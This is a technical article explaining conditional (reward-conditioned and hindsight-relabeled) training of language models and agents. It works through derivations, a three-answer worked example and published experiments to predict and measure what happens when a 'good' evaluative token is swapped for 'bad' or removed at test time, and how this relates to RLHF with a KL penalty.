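# Swapping and Removing Evaluative Tokens in Reward-Conditioned and Hindsight-Relabeled Training

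## How an evaluation becomes part of the model's input

Conditional training teaches a machine-learning model from feedback that the model receives as input before it produces an output. A person or a program judges a large set of outputs. Each judgement goes into the training text as a label directly before the output it describes, and the model learns which outputs follow "good" and which follow "bad". A user who wants a good output supplies the label "good". For language models, the label can be a word, a special symbol or a whole written critique, while agents that play games or control robots usually get a number. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, covers the numerical version under the heading of reinforcement learning via supervised learning.

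All these labels are evaluative tokens, which are pieces of input that indicate how good the accompanying output is. A token's valence is the part of its meaning that marks the output as good or bad, as distinct from any other information it carries about the output.

### Next-token training, policies and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training runs the model over existing text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which did come next becomes more probable. Over a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, training maximises

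$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

hence the name maximum-likelihood training. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, start from exactly this problem: a model that imitates internet text also imitates its falsehoods, insults and buggy code.

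In reinforcement learning, an agent in a given state takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates how well that step went. The return is the sum of the rewards. The agent's policy is a probability distribution over actions given the state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically comes once, when the answer is complete.

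In supervised learning, such as next-token training, the data contain the right answer, so the learner can measure its error. In reinforcement learning, the reward measures how useful the agent's action was but doesn't identify the best action. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) quote what Barto and Dietterich wrote in 2004 about turning a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this." Conditional training does something close to this conversion.

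### Two places for the evaluation

Suppose a model has answered prompt $x$ with output $y$, and a scorer has given the output reward $R$. One option is to use $R$ as a factor on the weight update. In reward-weighted regression, one of the methods that Korbak and colleagues compare, training maximises (written here for a single answer)

$$\exp(R/\beta)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the constant $\beta$ sets how much the reward matters. A high-scoring answer pulls harder on the weights. The exponential is never negative, so even a poor answer gets some push upward, but it loses ground to the better ones because probabilities must add up to one. Filtering, which throws away everything below a threshold, is the crude version with a factor of one or zero. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms go further in the other direction and let the factor turn negative, so that a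 poor answer becomes less likely outright. In each of these methods the score never appears in anything the model reads. After training, only its effect on the weights is left.

The alternative is to turn $R$ into an evaluative token $c$ and maximise

$$\log \pi(y \mid c, x).$$

Every example's gradient is now multiplied by the same factor, so bad answers count as much as good ones in training. Training on a bad answer makes the model more likely to produce that answer after the token for "bad".

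An evaluation is a learning signal if it determines which outputs training makes more or less likely, and conditioning information if it only selects among behaviours the model has already learned. The two are easy to confuse because conditional training also changes the weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts natural-language feedback by when it takes effect, and puts feedback-conditioned modelling among the methods where language serves as a learning signal. This is right about timing, but it leaves open whether the evaluation's valence sets the direction of the weight change or only marks the input under which the change applies.

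Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, derive a connection between the two options. They look for the policy with the highest expected return that stays within a fixed distance of the policy $\mu$ that gathered the data. In the solution, a trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of states and actions) with return $Z$ has probability

$$p^*(\tau, Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau, Z)\,\exp(Z/\beta).$$

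This is the exponential weighting again, and one could use it directly as a factor on the loss. But the expression also splits in two:

$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\,\exp(Z/\beta).$$

The left-hand part contains no exponential, so trajectories with a given return have the same distribution under the improved policy as in the old data, and ordinary unweighted training can fit that distribution. Only the right-hand part, which is a rule for choosing what return to request, favours high returns. At least in this idealised setting, the evaluation can therefore move from the weight update to the requested return.

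### Where the idea came from

Hindsight relabeling makes this possible by labeling a finished output with the result it achieved and training the model on it as if someone had requested that result. Srivastava and colleagues credit Kaelbling with first proposing the idea in 1993. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) brought it into deep reinforcement learning, and illustrates it with a hockey player who shoots and misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the algorithm can use the episode to learn how to hit that spot.

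In their toy problem, an agent flips one bit of an $n$-bit string at each step and gets a reward of −1 until the string matches a target. When $n$ is above 40, the agent will almost never reach the target by chance, so every reward it gets is −1. If the training data also record each episode with its final string as the target, many episodes become successes. The relabelled target has no valence, though, because no string is better than another, and the method still passes the recomputed rewards to a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm.

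Two years later, Schmidhuber (2019) took the step from goals to rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, which proposed feeding rewards in as commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" instead of predicting them. Any stretch of past experience, good or poor, correctly demonstrates some such command. One episode of 1,000 steps yields about half a million demonstrations, because every pair of time points defines a stretch with a known length and reward.

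Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm. For small problems, the agent uses a table of the fraction of recorded stretches that began with action $a$, among those that start in state $s$ and earn return $d^r$ in $d^h$ steps. In their four-state example, an agent in the start state takes action $a_1$ if the command is a return of 2 in one step, and $a_2$ if the command is a return of 1 in one step. It also takes $a_1$ if the command is a return of 1 in two steps, because $a_1$ earns 2 and the next action loses 1. The table does not rank commands, so the agent follows a command for a return of 1 as faithfully as a command for 2. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table and generalises to commands that never occurred. Kumar, Peng and Levine arrived at a closely related algorithm at the same time.

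A similar method appeared in language modelling for a different purpose. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) wanted to give users more control over generated text than a prompt does. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with control codes, most of which came from information that already accompanied the text, such as its site, discussion forum or web address. After the code for Wikipedia, the model writes encyclopedia prose, and after the code for horror, it writes horror. Codes can also be combined. In the paper's samples, "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case.

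The rating in that pair judges the product rather than the review, and a one-star review can be well written. The pair therefore does not swap an evaluation of the text, although it looks like the first example of such a swap. The training objective does not distinguish between the two kinds of judgment. To the model, "Rating: 1.0", "Horror" and a label meaning "badly written" are all prefixes that correlate with the text after them.

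In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) combined the two lines of work by using a GPT-style network, the architecture of language models, as a reinforcement-learning agent. The network reads an episode as a sequence of steps, each consisting of a return-to-go (the total reward still to come), a state and an action. Chen and colleagues used the return-to-go instead of the reward just received because the action should depend on what the user wants to happen next.

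### The recipe and its formats

The methods share four steps: collecting outputs, scoring them, training by maximum likelihood with each score placed before its output, and conditioning on a high score at test time.

The outputs may already exist, like web text or recorded play, or the model may generate them itself. They don't have to be good, since actions with mediocre returns are, as Kumar and colleagues put it, "optimal" supervision "for a mediocre policy". The score can come from any available judge. Korbak and colleagues score every sentence with a toxicity classifier, or every line of Python with a style checker, and split the scores at a threshold. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second language model writes a short critique of each answer.

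Researchers must choose whether to train the model to predict the labels as well as the text. Korbak and colleagues include the labels in the loss, so the model can generate its own labels partway through a text. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes preventing this by setting the probability of the unwanted label tokens to zero during sampling. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) leave the feedback words out of the loss.

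A numerical label, unlike a two-valued one, requires a choice of which value to request at test time. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests requesting the maximum reward. Srivastava and colleagues more cautiously request the average return of the best episodes so far. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, a target far above anything in the data requires the model to extrapolate, and the training objective does not constrain what happens then. In tasks with many steps, the program subtracts each step's reward from the target as the task proceeds.

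The table gives one training example for each common format. Quantile tokens come from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which sorts outputs by reward into equal-sized groups and gives each group its own token. The return-to-go row follows the shortest-path problem of Chen and colleagues, where the agent loses one point for each step it spends away from the goal.

| Format | What the model reads first | What it learns to produce |
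|---|---|---|
| Good/bad prefix | A special token for "good" | `total = a + b` |
| | A special token for "bad" | `total=a+b` |
| Quantile token | The token for the top third of rewards, then the prompt | "how are you?" |
| Return-to-go | −3, node A | Move to node B (next comes −2, node B, and so on) |
| Written critique | "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", then a request for a function that flattens a list | A working but slow function |
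| Chain | A question about explaining neural networks to a six-year-old, "Bad:", a weak answer, "Good:" | A strong answer |

These labels carry different amounts of information besides their valence. A good/bad prefix indicates which side of a threshold the output fell on. The −3 in the shortest-path example also gives the distance to the goal, three moves, which is useful for navigation whether or not one thinks of it as a grade. A critique can mention length, clarity and the presence of code, so swapping a favourable critique for an unfavourable one may change all of these at once. The chain includes a bad answer in the model's input for comparison.

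Some methods train once on a fixed dataset. Others repeatedly prompt the model with a high score, add the new outputs to the data with their true scores, and train again. The evaluation then influences which outputs the model trains on, as well as being part of its input. Srivastava and colleagues also keep only the best episodes in memory, and they warn that the finished agent may no longer reliably follow commands for low returns.

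### The question a good score leaves open

In normal use the favourable token is always present, because few users have a reason to ask for bad answers. Luo and colleagues call conditioning on negative feedback "rarely useful", though they do test it. A standard evaluation therefore measures only the quality of outputs under "good". A high score could mean that the model learned to produce both good and bad outputs and the token selects the good ones, or that training improved its outputs in general and the token adds little.

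The second account requires only ordinary effects of training. Further training on text that resembles the task may help regardless of the labels, and a loop that repeatedly conditions on high scores fills the data with better outputs. A network can also ignore one of its inputs. Kumar and colleagues had the target value multiply the network's intermediate layers to prevent the policy from ignoring it.

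Telling the accounts apart requires changing the input while keeping the weights fixed. A token swap replaces the favourable token with an unfavourable one. Replacing it with a meaningless token tests whether the model relies on the label at all. Token removal runs the model with no label, but if every training example began with a label, the model was never trained on inputs without one. One precaution is to include a null token, an empty or neutral label, in part of the training data, which Luo and colleagues suggest as an extension of their method. None of these tests can be run on a model trained purely by weighting its examples, because the evaluations affected its training but never appeared in its input.

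## What the training objective predicts for a swapped or missing token

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, conditional training leads to a specific distribution over answers for each token, which we can derive with a short calculation without training a model. Real models fall short of this distribution, but we can use it to predict what swapping or removing a token should do if the token only selects among learned behaviours, and what should happen if the evaluation acted as a learning signal instead.

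### The optimum of conditional training

The behaviour distribution $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers in the training data before anyone splits them by evaluation. An evaluator gives answer $y$ the label $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x, y)$. The label can vary because evaluators disagree, and one evaluator may judge the same answer differently on different days.

Training maximises the average of $\log \pi(y \mid c, x)$ over all the pairs of answers and labels that result. Grouped by label, that average is

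$$\sum_c p(c \mid x) \sum_y p(y \mid x, c)\, \log \pi(y \mid c, x).$$

An average log-probability is highest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. For each label, the best policy therefore gives every answer as often as it occurs among the answers with that label. Bayes' rule turns this into

$$\pi^*(y \mid c, x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of all answers that received label $c$. Under "good", the model gives each answer as often as the data did, scaled up or down by how likely the evaluator is to call that answer good.

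Luo and colleagues derive this formula for written critiques. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives it for agents given a target return, with the probability of reaching that return replacing the evaluator. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this result as an importance-weighted behaviour policy. During training the label depends on the answer, but at test time the user chooses the label and the answer depends on it.

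Suppose a question has three possible answers. One is correct and concise, one is correct but padded, and one is wrong. The evaluator rates correct answers and short answers higher, but sometimes makes mistakes.

| Answer | Share in the data | Chance of "good" | Share under "good" | Share under "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 20% | 90% | 43.9% | 3.4% |
| Correct and padded | 30% | 60% | 43.9% | 20.3% |
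| Wrong | 50% | 10% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | | **87.8%** | **23.7%** |

Each entry in the "good" column is the product of the first two columns (0.18, 0.18 and 0.05) divided by the sum of those products, 0.41. The "bad" column is calculated the same way from the remaining chances of 10%, 40% and 90%, whose products sum to 0.59. Swapping the token therefore lowers accuracy from about 88% to about 24%.

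The weighted average of the two results matches the accuracy of the data, since 41% of 87.8 plus 59% of 23.7 is 50. Conditional training on a fixed dataset sorts the existing answers so that a user can ask for the better ones, but it adds no correct answers to the mixture.

Dividing one column by the other shows how the swap changes the share of each answer:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid \text{bad}, x)}{\pi^*(y \mid \text{good}, x)} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}.$$

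The first factor is the same for every answer. It compares how many answers received each label, so it depends on both the data and the evaluator. The second factor differs between answers and depends only on the evaluator, so the evaluator alone determines which answers gain from the swap relative to the others. In the example, the swap makes the concise answer about 13 times rarer, the padded answer about twice as rare and the wrong answer about six times more common. The swap favours padding even among correct answers, because the evaluator rates padded answers lower. If the evaluator assigned labels at random, the swap would change nothing. An answer that never occurs in the data has probability zero under either token.

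The formula guarantees some improvement over the data, but not the best possible result. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that a policy conditioned on an outcome does at least as well at that outcome as the policy that gathered the data. A model given "good" produces typical good answers, including some wrong ones that win approval by luck. The evaluator would approve of 41% of the answers in the data and 67% of the model's answers under "good", but always giving the concise answer would win approval 90% of the time.

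### Exchanging the two labels

Suppose a programmer swaps "good" and "bad" throughout the training data, and users then ask for "bad" when they want a good answer. Let $\sigma$ be the swap. It only renames the tokens in each term of the loss, so a policy $\pi(y \mid \sigma(c), x)$ has the same loss on the new data as $\pi(y \mid c, x)$ had on the old. The best policy is therefore the old best policy with the two tokens swapped, and it still reaches 88%.

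The training objective does not depend on whether a label means "good" or "bad". That meaning affects which answers the evaluator groups under the same label and which label the user requests.

Eysenbach and colleagues write out the two-label loss in a way that makes the symmetry visible. They relabel experience so that it counts as a demonstration either of maximising reward ($e_1$) or of minimising it ($e_0$). For an action $a$ in state $s$ with expected future reward $q$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the objective is

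$$q \,\log \pi(a \mid s, e_1) + (1-q)\,\log \pi(a \mid s, e_0).$$

The expression stays the same if we replace $q$ with $1-q$ and exchange the labels. Dropping the second term breaks this symmetry and leaves a form of reward-weighted regression. In the three-answer example, this one-sided loss weights the answers by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and its optimum is again the 88% policy. Both kinds of objective therefore lead to the same policy under "good".

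With a neural network, the second term isn't quite separable from the first, because the network uses the same weights for both labels. It can learn things from bad answers that it also uses for good ones. Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage over filtering, since the model can learn from all the text without imitating the undesirable part by default.

The symmetry argument also requires tokens that start out interchangeable, as new special tokens nearly do. When Korbak and colleagues added labels to existing models, they set each label's embedding (the vector that represents a token in the network) to the average of all other tokens' embeddings, plus a little random noise. Ordinary words such as "good" and "bad" already have meanings from earlier training, so swapping them may change how quickly or how well a model approaches the optimum, but it does not change the optimum.

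Labels also differ in frequency, but as Luo and colleagues point out, the mix of labels in training does not affect the optimum as long as each label occurs. With limited data, a network will probably learn a rare label less well, whether that label is favourable or not.

Reinforcement learning has no such symmetry. A policy-gradient method generates answers, scores them and moves the weights in the direction

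$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reward multiplies the gradient, so reversing the reward's sign reverses the update. In the three-answer example, a reward of +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad" gives expected rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.8. If the policy starts at the behaviour distribution and has one adjustable score for each answer, the gradient for those scores is +0.196, +0.114 and −0.310. Reversing the reward changes the sign of each value. If training continues without limit, the policy converges to always giving the concise answer under the original reward and always giving the wrong answer under the reversed one.

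Methods other than reinforcement learning can also have this asymmetry. Korbak and colleagues also tested unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of high-scoring text in the usual way but maximises $\log(1-\pi)$ for each token of low-scoring text. Swapping the evaluations would teach the model to avoid good text and write bad text.

Luo and colleagues note that when a model generates its own training data, training on those samples amounts to a policy gradient with an advantage of 1 for every answer. The advantage multiplies the gradient for each answer and normally measures how much better than expected the answer was. If the model trains under the same input it answered under, a constant advantage produces no update on average, because the gradients for different answers cancel. The average update comes from relabeling, as when the model answers under "good", the evaluator rates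 the answer bad, and training then pairs that answer with "bad".

### The same policy from reinforcement learning

Developers of language models rarely maximise reward alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, they fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, and then maximise that reward while keeping the policy close to its starting point. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

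$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as $\pi$ favours answers that are rare under $\mu$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

Luo and colleagues show that conditional training is a solution to this problem for one choice of reward. Set $\beta = 1$ and let the reward be $\log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$, the logarithm of the chance that the evaluator approves. Collecting the logarithms gives

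$$J(\pi) = \log p(\text{good} \mid x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid \text{good}, x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*(\cdot \mid \text{good}, x)$. The best policy under this reward is therefore the one that conditional training produces under "good".

The 88% policy has the highest possible total, −0.89, which is $\log 0.41$. Leaving the behaviour distribution unchanged incurs no penalty but gives a poor reward, for a total of −1.33. Always giving the concise answer gets the best reward, but the large penalty brings the total down to −1.71.

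The match depends on the penalty weight $\beta$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that, for any $\beta$, the optimum is proportional to $\mu(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, the exponential form that Kumar, Peng and Levine also derived. With the same reward, halving the penalty squares the evaluator's probabilities, as conditioning on two independent verdicts of "good" would, and raises accuracy to 98%. Doubling the penalty takes their square roots and lowers accuracy to 73%. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy gives only the concise answer, which no finite number of such verdicts would achieve.

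Luo and colleagues also consider a perfect evaluator, such as a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. If every correct answer gets "good" and no wrong answer does, the model reproduces only the correct part of the data when given "good". In the example, it would give the concise answer 40% of the time and the padded one 60%. That policy also maximises a plain reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, with no penalty, as does every other policy that is always right.

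Reinforcement learning with the penalty and conditional training share the optimum $\pi^*$, but the first minimises the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and the second minimises the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. Luo and colleagues chose the forward version because they can collect critiques from a judge but can't compute the probability that a judge would write a particular critique, which the reward requires. Both divergences reach zero at $\pi^*$ if the network can represent it exactly, but otherwise the results may differ. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, cites a finding that the two directions trade off diversity against the satisfaction of preferences differently, and describes the tendencies of such methods as poorly understood.

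A larger difference remains even at the exact optimum. Reinforcement learning produces a single policy, with no token to swap to get the 24% policy. Producing that policy would take a second training run with $\log p(\text{bad} \mid x,y)$ as the reward. Reversing the sign of the original reward would lead to an accuracy of 13% instead, because $-\log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$ penalizes likely approval rather than rewarding likely disapproval.

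### Does Bayesian inference dissolve the distinction?

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) draw a stronger conclusion from this kind of equivalence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If they are right, an RLHF-style learning signal is itself a way of conditioning, and the two may differ mostly in name.

The paper first argues that without the KL penalty, reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, illustrates this with a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough, so infinitely many sentences would have qualified, but the model converged on a narrow set of outputs that repeated the word as often as possible.

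With the penalty, the optimum is a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley define a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" for text $y$ with probability $\exp(r(y))$, where the reward is never positive. If $r(y)$ is the log-probability that the text is inoffensive, the optimum is the original model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Conditioning on the label "good" in conditional training is the same construction.

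They then separate two tasks: choosing the target distribution and finding a way to sample from it. One way to sample is to retrain the weights. Another is to draw answers from the unchanged model and discard those the evaluator rejects. In the three-answer example, 88% of the accepted answers are correct, and getting each accepted answer takes about 2.4 draws.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley support their view with a double dissociation. Reward maximisation fails without the divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They infer that the divergence term, not reward maximisation, accounts for the success of RLHF. This is a reasonable argument about why RLHF keeps its outputs fluent and varied, but it has less bearing on what a model does with a different input.

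The word "conditioning" has two meanings here. In probability theory, conditioning on an event means restricting a distribution to the cases where the event holds. Discarding rejected answers, RLHF at its optimum and conditional training all do this for the event "the evaluator approves", so they share one target distribution. In conditional training, the event is also an input, so the user can name a different one after training. The effect of a token swap depends on a second distribution, conditioned on that other event, which only some of the procedures produce.

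The Bayesian form also fits nearly every outcome, so a good fit is weak evidence about how the evaluation affected the model during training. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) defines an aligned model as the original one conditioned on approval, and notes that any preference-aligned model can be expressed in the RLHF framework, even if it was trained without a reward. Given the original distribution $\mu$ and almost any new distribution $\pi$, the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\mu)$ makes $\pi$ the optimum. The model's policy under "bad" can be described this way too, with a reward for disapproval.

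The predicted response to a swap depends on whether the objective gives the unfavourable token its own target, not on whether training uses reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Reward-weighted regression and ordinary RLHF do not give it one. Reinforcement learning could do so if both tokens appeared in the input and each had a separate reward, $\log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$ under "good" and $\log p(\text{bad} \mid x,y)$ under "bad". At the optimum, that model would respond to a swap exactly as a conditionally trained one does.

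Real training may not reach the posterior. Korbak's thesis claims the equivalence only in the limit, and distinguishes it from the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that policies from RLHF in practice are best understood as conditional models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports one reason for doubt. In a large RLHF experiment, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the initial model, which suggests that most of the training stayed near the starting point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account does not yet explain this pattern.

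*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a threshold. The penalty increases the reward that training measures, but not the reward that developers care about. A policy whose training stops early has moved towards a posterior without reaching it, and it isn't obvious what evidence, if any, the policy is conditioned on.

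Readers of the forum version disagreed about whether the posterior is desirable. One commenter called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and preferred to put whatever matters, including variety, into the reward. Another replied that the penalty lets developers interpret feedback as specifying a particular conditional distribution, which is valuable if the feedback is too unreliable to optimise hard. A third asked about models that act in an environment over several steps, where one may want the best action. The person who replied conceded that the answer depends on whether the goal is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. The disagreement is about goals, and either side could accept the same prediction for a token swap.

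### When the token is missing or unfamiliar

It is tempting to expect that a model without its token will fall back on the behaviour distribution. The reasoning would be that a model with no information about the label should average over the labels in proportion to their frequency:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

This is true of the data, but if every training example carries a label, the policy without a label never appears in the loss, and nothing rewards the network for computing this average. Luo and colleagues state the optimum only for feedback that can occur in training. For other inputs, networks with identical loss could behave completely differently. Without a label, one might answer as if given "good" and be right 88% of the time, another might answer as if given "bad", and a third might produce nonsense because the input is unlike anything in its training.

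Leaving some examples unlabelled removes the ambiguity, because the missing label then acts as a third label. If the programmer chooses these examples at random, every answer has the same chance of being unlabelled. That chance cancels in Bayes' rule, so without a label the model predicts the behaviour distribution, with an accuracy of 50%. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) uses the same method for image generators, replacing the image category with a null token in some examples so that one network learns both the conditional and the unconditional distribution.

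The examples left unlabelled do have to be chosen at random. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that 10% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones go without a label, perhaps because raters skip answers they find confusing. Only 25% of the unlabelled answers are then correct, and the model's accuracy when given no label is also 25%. Removing the label would lower accuracy far below the 50% in the full data, and an experimenter who assumed random omission would misread the result.

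Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of training sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved their measure of general ability with a negligible increase in undesirable content. That measure compares the model with GPT-3 using unlabelled text that GPT-3 wrote. They conjecture that such text is unfamiliar to a model that has seen only labelled sentences, and that a little exposure helps.

Their models can also produce the mixture by generating the labels themselves. Without a token in the prompt, a well-trained model of this kind will write "good" or "bad" in the proportions of the data and then answer accordingly. In the three-answer example, it will write "good" 41% of the time and have an overall accuracy of 50%. Blocking the label tokens, as Korbak and colleagues do for some of their tasks, forces the model to write unlabelled text instead. "Removing the token" can therefore refer to two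 experiments with different expected results.

The effect of a nonsense token also depends on what followed it in training. If the token never appeared in training, the objective does not constrain what the model produces after it. If it appeared before randomly chosen answers, it was effectively a null token, and the model should reproduce the behaviour distribution. If it appeared before every answer that the evaluator approved, the symmetry argument applies and it works as well as "good". Experimenters who report the effect of a nonsense token therefore also need to report what followed it in training.

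### Predictions for the tests

A mixed case arises in methods that repeatedly ask the model for good answers and retrain on the results. If each round uses only the newest answers, the behaviour distribution for the second round is the 88% policy from the first. Accuracy after the second round is 98% under "good" and 67% under "bad", and after the third it is 99.8% and 93%. The token still works as the formula requires, but it now selects from a much better set of answers, so most answers are correct even under "bad".

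Eysenbach and colleagues prove that such a loop reaches the best policy for the requested outcome if the agent always collects data under that one request and every update is exact. Collecting data under several requests is riskier, because each round then starts from an average of the policies for all of them. In one of their examples, with two tasks that call for different actions, this averaging lowers the agent's returns by about 13%.

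The table gives the expected accuracy for the three-answer example. "Pure conditioning" is a model after one round of conditional training on fixed data. "Pure learning signal" is a model that learned the 88% policy in its weights and ignores any token. "Mixture" is the model after the second round.

| Test | Pure conditioning | Pure learning signal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable token | 88% | 88% | 98% |
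| Token swap at test time | 24% | 88% | 67% |
| Token removal, some training examples randomly unlabelled | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Token removal, all training examples labelled | Not fixed by the objective | 88% | Not fixed by the objective |
| Nonsense token that is new at test time | Not fixed by the objective | 88% | Not fixed by the objective |
| Nonsense tokens in place of both labels, in training and in use | 88% | 88% | 98% |

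The size of the drop after a swap is not reliable evidence by itself, because pure conditioning also produces a small drop when the evaluator can barely tell good answers from bad ones. Comparing accuracy with that of the original data is more informative. Under pure conditioning, the accuracies for the two labels must average out to the accuracy of the behaviour distribution, so they cannot both be higher. In the mixture, both are higher, at 98% and 67% against 50% in the original data. The same comparison is needed when a swap has no effect, because a model that learned nothing from the evaluations would also be unaffected by the swap, but its accuracy would stay at 50%.

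The baseline has to come from the training data, which may differ from the output of the model that generated them. Luo and colleagues, for instance, discard every problem on which their base model's answers are all correct or all wrong, then keep one correct and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. Half the answers in their offline training data are therefore correct, regardless of the base model's accuracy.

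All these percentages also assume that the program samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. Luo and colleagues evaluate with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If a program always chose the most probable answer in the three-answer example, accuracy would be 100% under "good" and 0% under "bad". It would also be 0% with a null token, because the most common single answer in the data is wrong, even though half of all answers are correct. Korbak and colleagues sample, but with settings that favour likely tokens. Such settings can exaggerate the effect of a swap and break the balance between the labels, so measured accuracy under "good" or "bad" may not match the formula even if the network has learned the optimum.

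## What language models do when asked for bad answers

Luo and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics answers that each followed a written critique. When they then asked it for an answer that would earn a bad critique, its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 17.1%. Few experiments with language models test a swap this directly. The researchers also varied the descriptive parts of the critique and gave the same critiques to a model without this training.

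### A model trained on written critiques

Luo and colleagues call their model a feedback-conditional policy. They began with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that had been trained on ordinary text but not to follow instructions. They had it write eight answers to each of 251,000 mathematics problems, then kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, then wrote the critiques. It had the reference answer to each problem, so it should rarely have misjudged whether an answer was correct. It was instructed to summarize the answer and its reasoning in one to three sentences, in general terms, without pointing out where the answer went wrong. The critique comes before the answer in training, so naming the faulty step would have revealed part of the solution. A user also couldn't write such a critique for a problem that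 the model has yet to attempt.

In training, each critique came before its problem, between two special tokens. For the test, Luo and colleagues picked four representative critiques from the training data and put each before the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics benchmark. The last column of the table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model that its developers trained to follow instructions but not to use critiques.

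| Critique | Accuracy | Answers with code | Average length | Accuracy of Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: accurate, clear, concise, correct conclusion | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 | 76.2% |
| Negative: incoherent, incomplete, random, unfocused, unclear, disorganized | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 | 77.4% |
| Neutral: correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 | 77.5% |
| Code: correct and clear, slightly verbose, superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 | 76.6% |

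The base model scored 63.8% before this training. The trained model scores higher than that when given the positive critique and far lower when given the negative one, which is the pattern expected from pure conditioning. A model that had become better at mathematics but ignored the critique would have scored about the same in every row.

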